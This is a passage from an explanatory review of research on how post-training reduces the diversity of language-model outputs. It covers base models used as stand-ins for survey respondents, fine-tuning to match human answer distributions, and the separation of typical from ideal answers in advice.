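Only the gap for Qwen3 is large. A combination of two models did better than any of these, at 0.280. In this "tandem" method, a base model writes several possible messages and a post-trained model picks one but cannot edit it. MAUVE scores stayed close to those of the base models.

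The tandem method could bring back the bias it is meant to avoid. Suppose 40% of the base model's messages are polite and the post-trained model picks a polite one whenever it can. With eight messages to choose from, it would pick a polite one 98% of the time. Kang's scores suggest that nothing so extreme happened, but a developer using this method should check which kinds of message the post-trained model tends to pick.

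To simulate particular people, Kang has a base model answer open questions such as "Tell me about yourself" and puts the resulting life story at the start of the prompt. The researchers then select stories whose narrators match the demographics of a real survey sample. On Pew Research Center surveys, using these stories produced answers closer to those of real people than listing a person's characteristics did. For under-represented groups, the match improved by up to 18% and the consistency of the answers by up to 27%.

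Such elaborate prompts are necessary because base models follow instructions badly. When Sorensen and colleagues gave base models only a description of a task, fewer than 20% of the models' responses were valid, compared with more than 70% for post-trained models. On questions with a fixed set of answers, base models put only about half of their probability on those answers. Examples help a great deal, but someone has to write or find them.

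Base models also lack safety training, and the strongest ones are rarely public. The text they learn from comes from people who write, on subjects they choose to write about, so a base model can match Reddit almost perfectly and still be wrong about how often drivers stop at red lights.

### Training a model to match people

Developers can also train a model directly on how people answer. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,362 questions from US surveys, together with the answers of 22 groups such as Southerners, Democrats and people with a low income. They trained four base models on most of the questions to minimise

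Σ p_people(a) × log(p_people(a) / p_model(a))

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. The penalty is large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people choose. Training on only the most common answer to each question worked much less well.

The researchers tested the models on new questions and measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real ones. For Llama 3 70B, the distance fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after training. For comparison, an even split across the answers scores 0.178, and two samples of real people differ by 0.031. Across the four models, the distance fell by 32% to 40%. The paper's headline figure of up to 46% is higher than its results imply for any of the models. The smallest model improved almost as much for age groups, which were not in its training data, as for groups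 that were.

More data would help, but slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as many questions, or about 80,000, would bring the distance down to 0.07 for one of the smaller models. Even a model that matched the surveys perfectly would reproduce any answers people gave to make themselves look good.

Training can correct too much variety as well as too little. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same question are identical, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. If people split 70/30 between two answers, that chance is 0.58. If a model splits 98/2, it is 0.96, and dividing the model's figure by the people's gives 1.66. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little.

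Before training, three of the four models tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three large surveys. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1. A small amount of training raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey, but more data brought it back down. With more than about 3,000 training examples, each a single person's answer to one question, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey. The same models also wrote computer programs. Before training, two models' programs were more varied than people's and two models' were less varied, and training moved all four towards the human level.

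A model can match the variety in people's answers and still get the answers wrong. If people divide 70/30 and the model predicts 30/70, its ratio is a perfect 1, but it is wrong about the majority. The paper proves the converse, that a model whose distribution is close enough to people's must have about the right variety.

Sorensen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of tasks. The answers to these tasks, of which there are more than 90, naturally vary, as in giving opinions, writing poems and drawing random numbers. Each training example contains a description of the task followed by several answers in random order, and the model learns to predict each answer. It has only the description when it predicts the first answer, so the best it can do is spread its probability over everything that fits. For later answers, it has to learn from the earlier ones. The table gives average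 results on new tasks for base and post-trained models, with and without this training.

| Starting model | Spectrum Tuning | Divergence from the real distribution | Different valid answers in 100 tries, no examples | Same, with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Post-trained | No | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Base | Yes | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| Post-trained | Yes | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

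After this training, post-trained models matched the real distributions as closely as base models did. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that post-training permanently destroys a model's information about how people differ. In Suh and colleagues' tests of the older Llama 2, however, the post-trained version remained clearly worse than the base version on a new survey after both had the same training.

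However, the repaired models are not good all-round assistants. They do about as well as base models on general tests, but worse than ordinary post-trained models. They also often ignore precise instructions, such as a word limit. Sorensen and colleagues admit that giving the single best reply and matching a distribution may conflict so much that developers will need a specialised model for each.

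Separate models for advising people and standing in for them need not cost twice as much as one. Suh and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. A company could load those numbers when it wants a stand-in and remove them when it wants an adviser.

Another approach tries to keep the variety from being lost at all. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, first show that the loss gets worse with size. Larger base models tell more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models generally tell less varied stories. The researchers blame the narrow range of content in post-training data and split a response to a prompt x into its content z and its wording y:

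P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

In one method, researchers put a short note on the topic, setting and so on before each document during the initial training, so the model learns to write the note first. In post-training, the model learns to write good responses to a given note, but its errors in predicting the notes themselves don't count, so its range of content should stay as it was. For stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter post-trained model and its base version.

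The method suits fiction better than advice. When someone asks how to treat a fever, post-training ought to change the mix of remedies the model learned from the internet. A model that kept that mix would suggest folk remedies as often as the internet mentions them, and explain them clearly. The method would also have to be adapted for models that stand in for people, because Springer and colleagues measured how varied the content was, not whether it matched any group of people.

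### When the ideal belongs in the answer

Sometimes a user wants a mixture of what is common and what is good, for instance when they ask for ideas for a free afternoon. Bear and colleagues think the human mind mixes the two to narrow down such choices. Even a stand-in may be more useful if it behaves better than real people, such as when a new teacher wants to practise on an easy class first.

Mixing what is typical with what is ideal does harm in a forecast. Suppose kitchen renovations take ten weeks on average and people think six would be ideal. If a model advising families blends the two and predicts eight, many of them will be without a kitchen for longer than they planned. The model can still recommend ways to finish sooner, but it should start from the correct average.

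Any ideal in a model's answer also comes from somebody. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) points out that AI companies steer models towards what the companies consider safe and desirable, which unintentionally narrows other behaviour. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse, who was usually a woman in a relationship with a man unless the prompt indicated otherwise. Same-sex relationships became more common when the story began with a male nurse.

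The company may not have chosen this default. Most nurses are women, so it may reflect what is common rather than anyone's ideal. Rios-Sialer proposes that the people affected say which differences matter to them before anyone measures how varied a model's outputs are. That makes the standard explicit, but it doesn't settle whose standard to use when people want different things.

A user usually can't tell whose ideal an answer contains. "Two hours of television is normal" could be a measured average, a summary of people's opinions or the model's own recommendation. A model giving advice could easily separate these by stating the average, saying whose ideal it is quoting and labeling its own recommendation as advice. The user could then accept the facts without taking the advice.

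Presenting the ideal as the average is worse than leaving it vague, because it can change what people want. Participants in Deutchman and colleagues' research changed their moral views after hearing how common a behaviour was. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so a system may be satisfying preferences it created. If a chatbot tells people that others watch only an hour and a half, some will come to think they should too, and a later survey would find that users agree with the chatbot.

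In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People work out their preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and between situations. Adding up many people's preferences doesn't show what is good for them or acceptable to them. Tan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate them.

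This approach fits the two jobs well. A stand-in that reproduces a rude customer meets the standard for its role, while an adviser that is rude to a customer doesn't. The approach would also let developers ask annotators whether a reply meets the standard for an adviser or for a stand-in, instead of which of two replies is better.

A defender of preferences can reply that negotiation still depends on them. The negotiators will argue for the standards they prefer, and those with more power may get their way. The agreement will then record what the negotiators approve of, which is no more proof of what is right than a survey would be. A good assistant also has to consider what its user wants, since how someone spends a free evening, for example, is mostly their own business. Tan and colleagues' argument is therefore a more convincing case against maximising preferences than against asking people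 about them.
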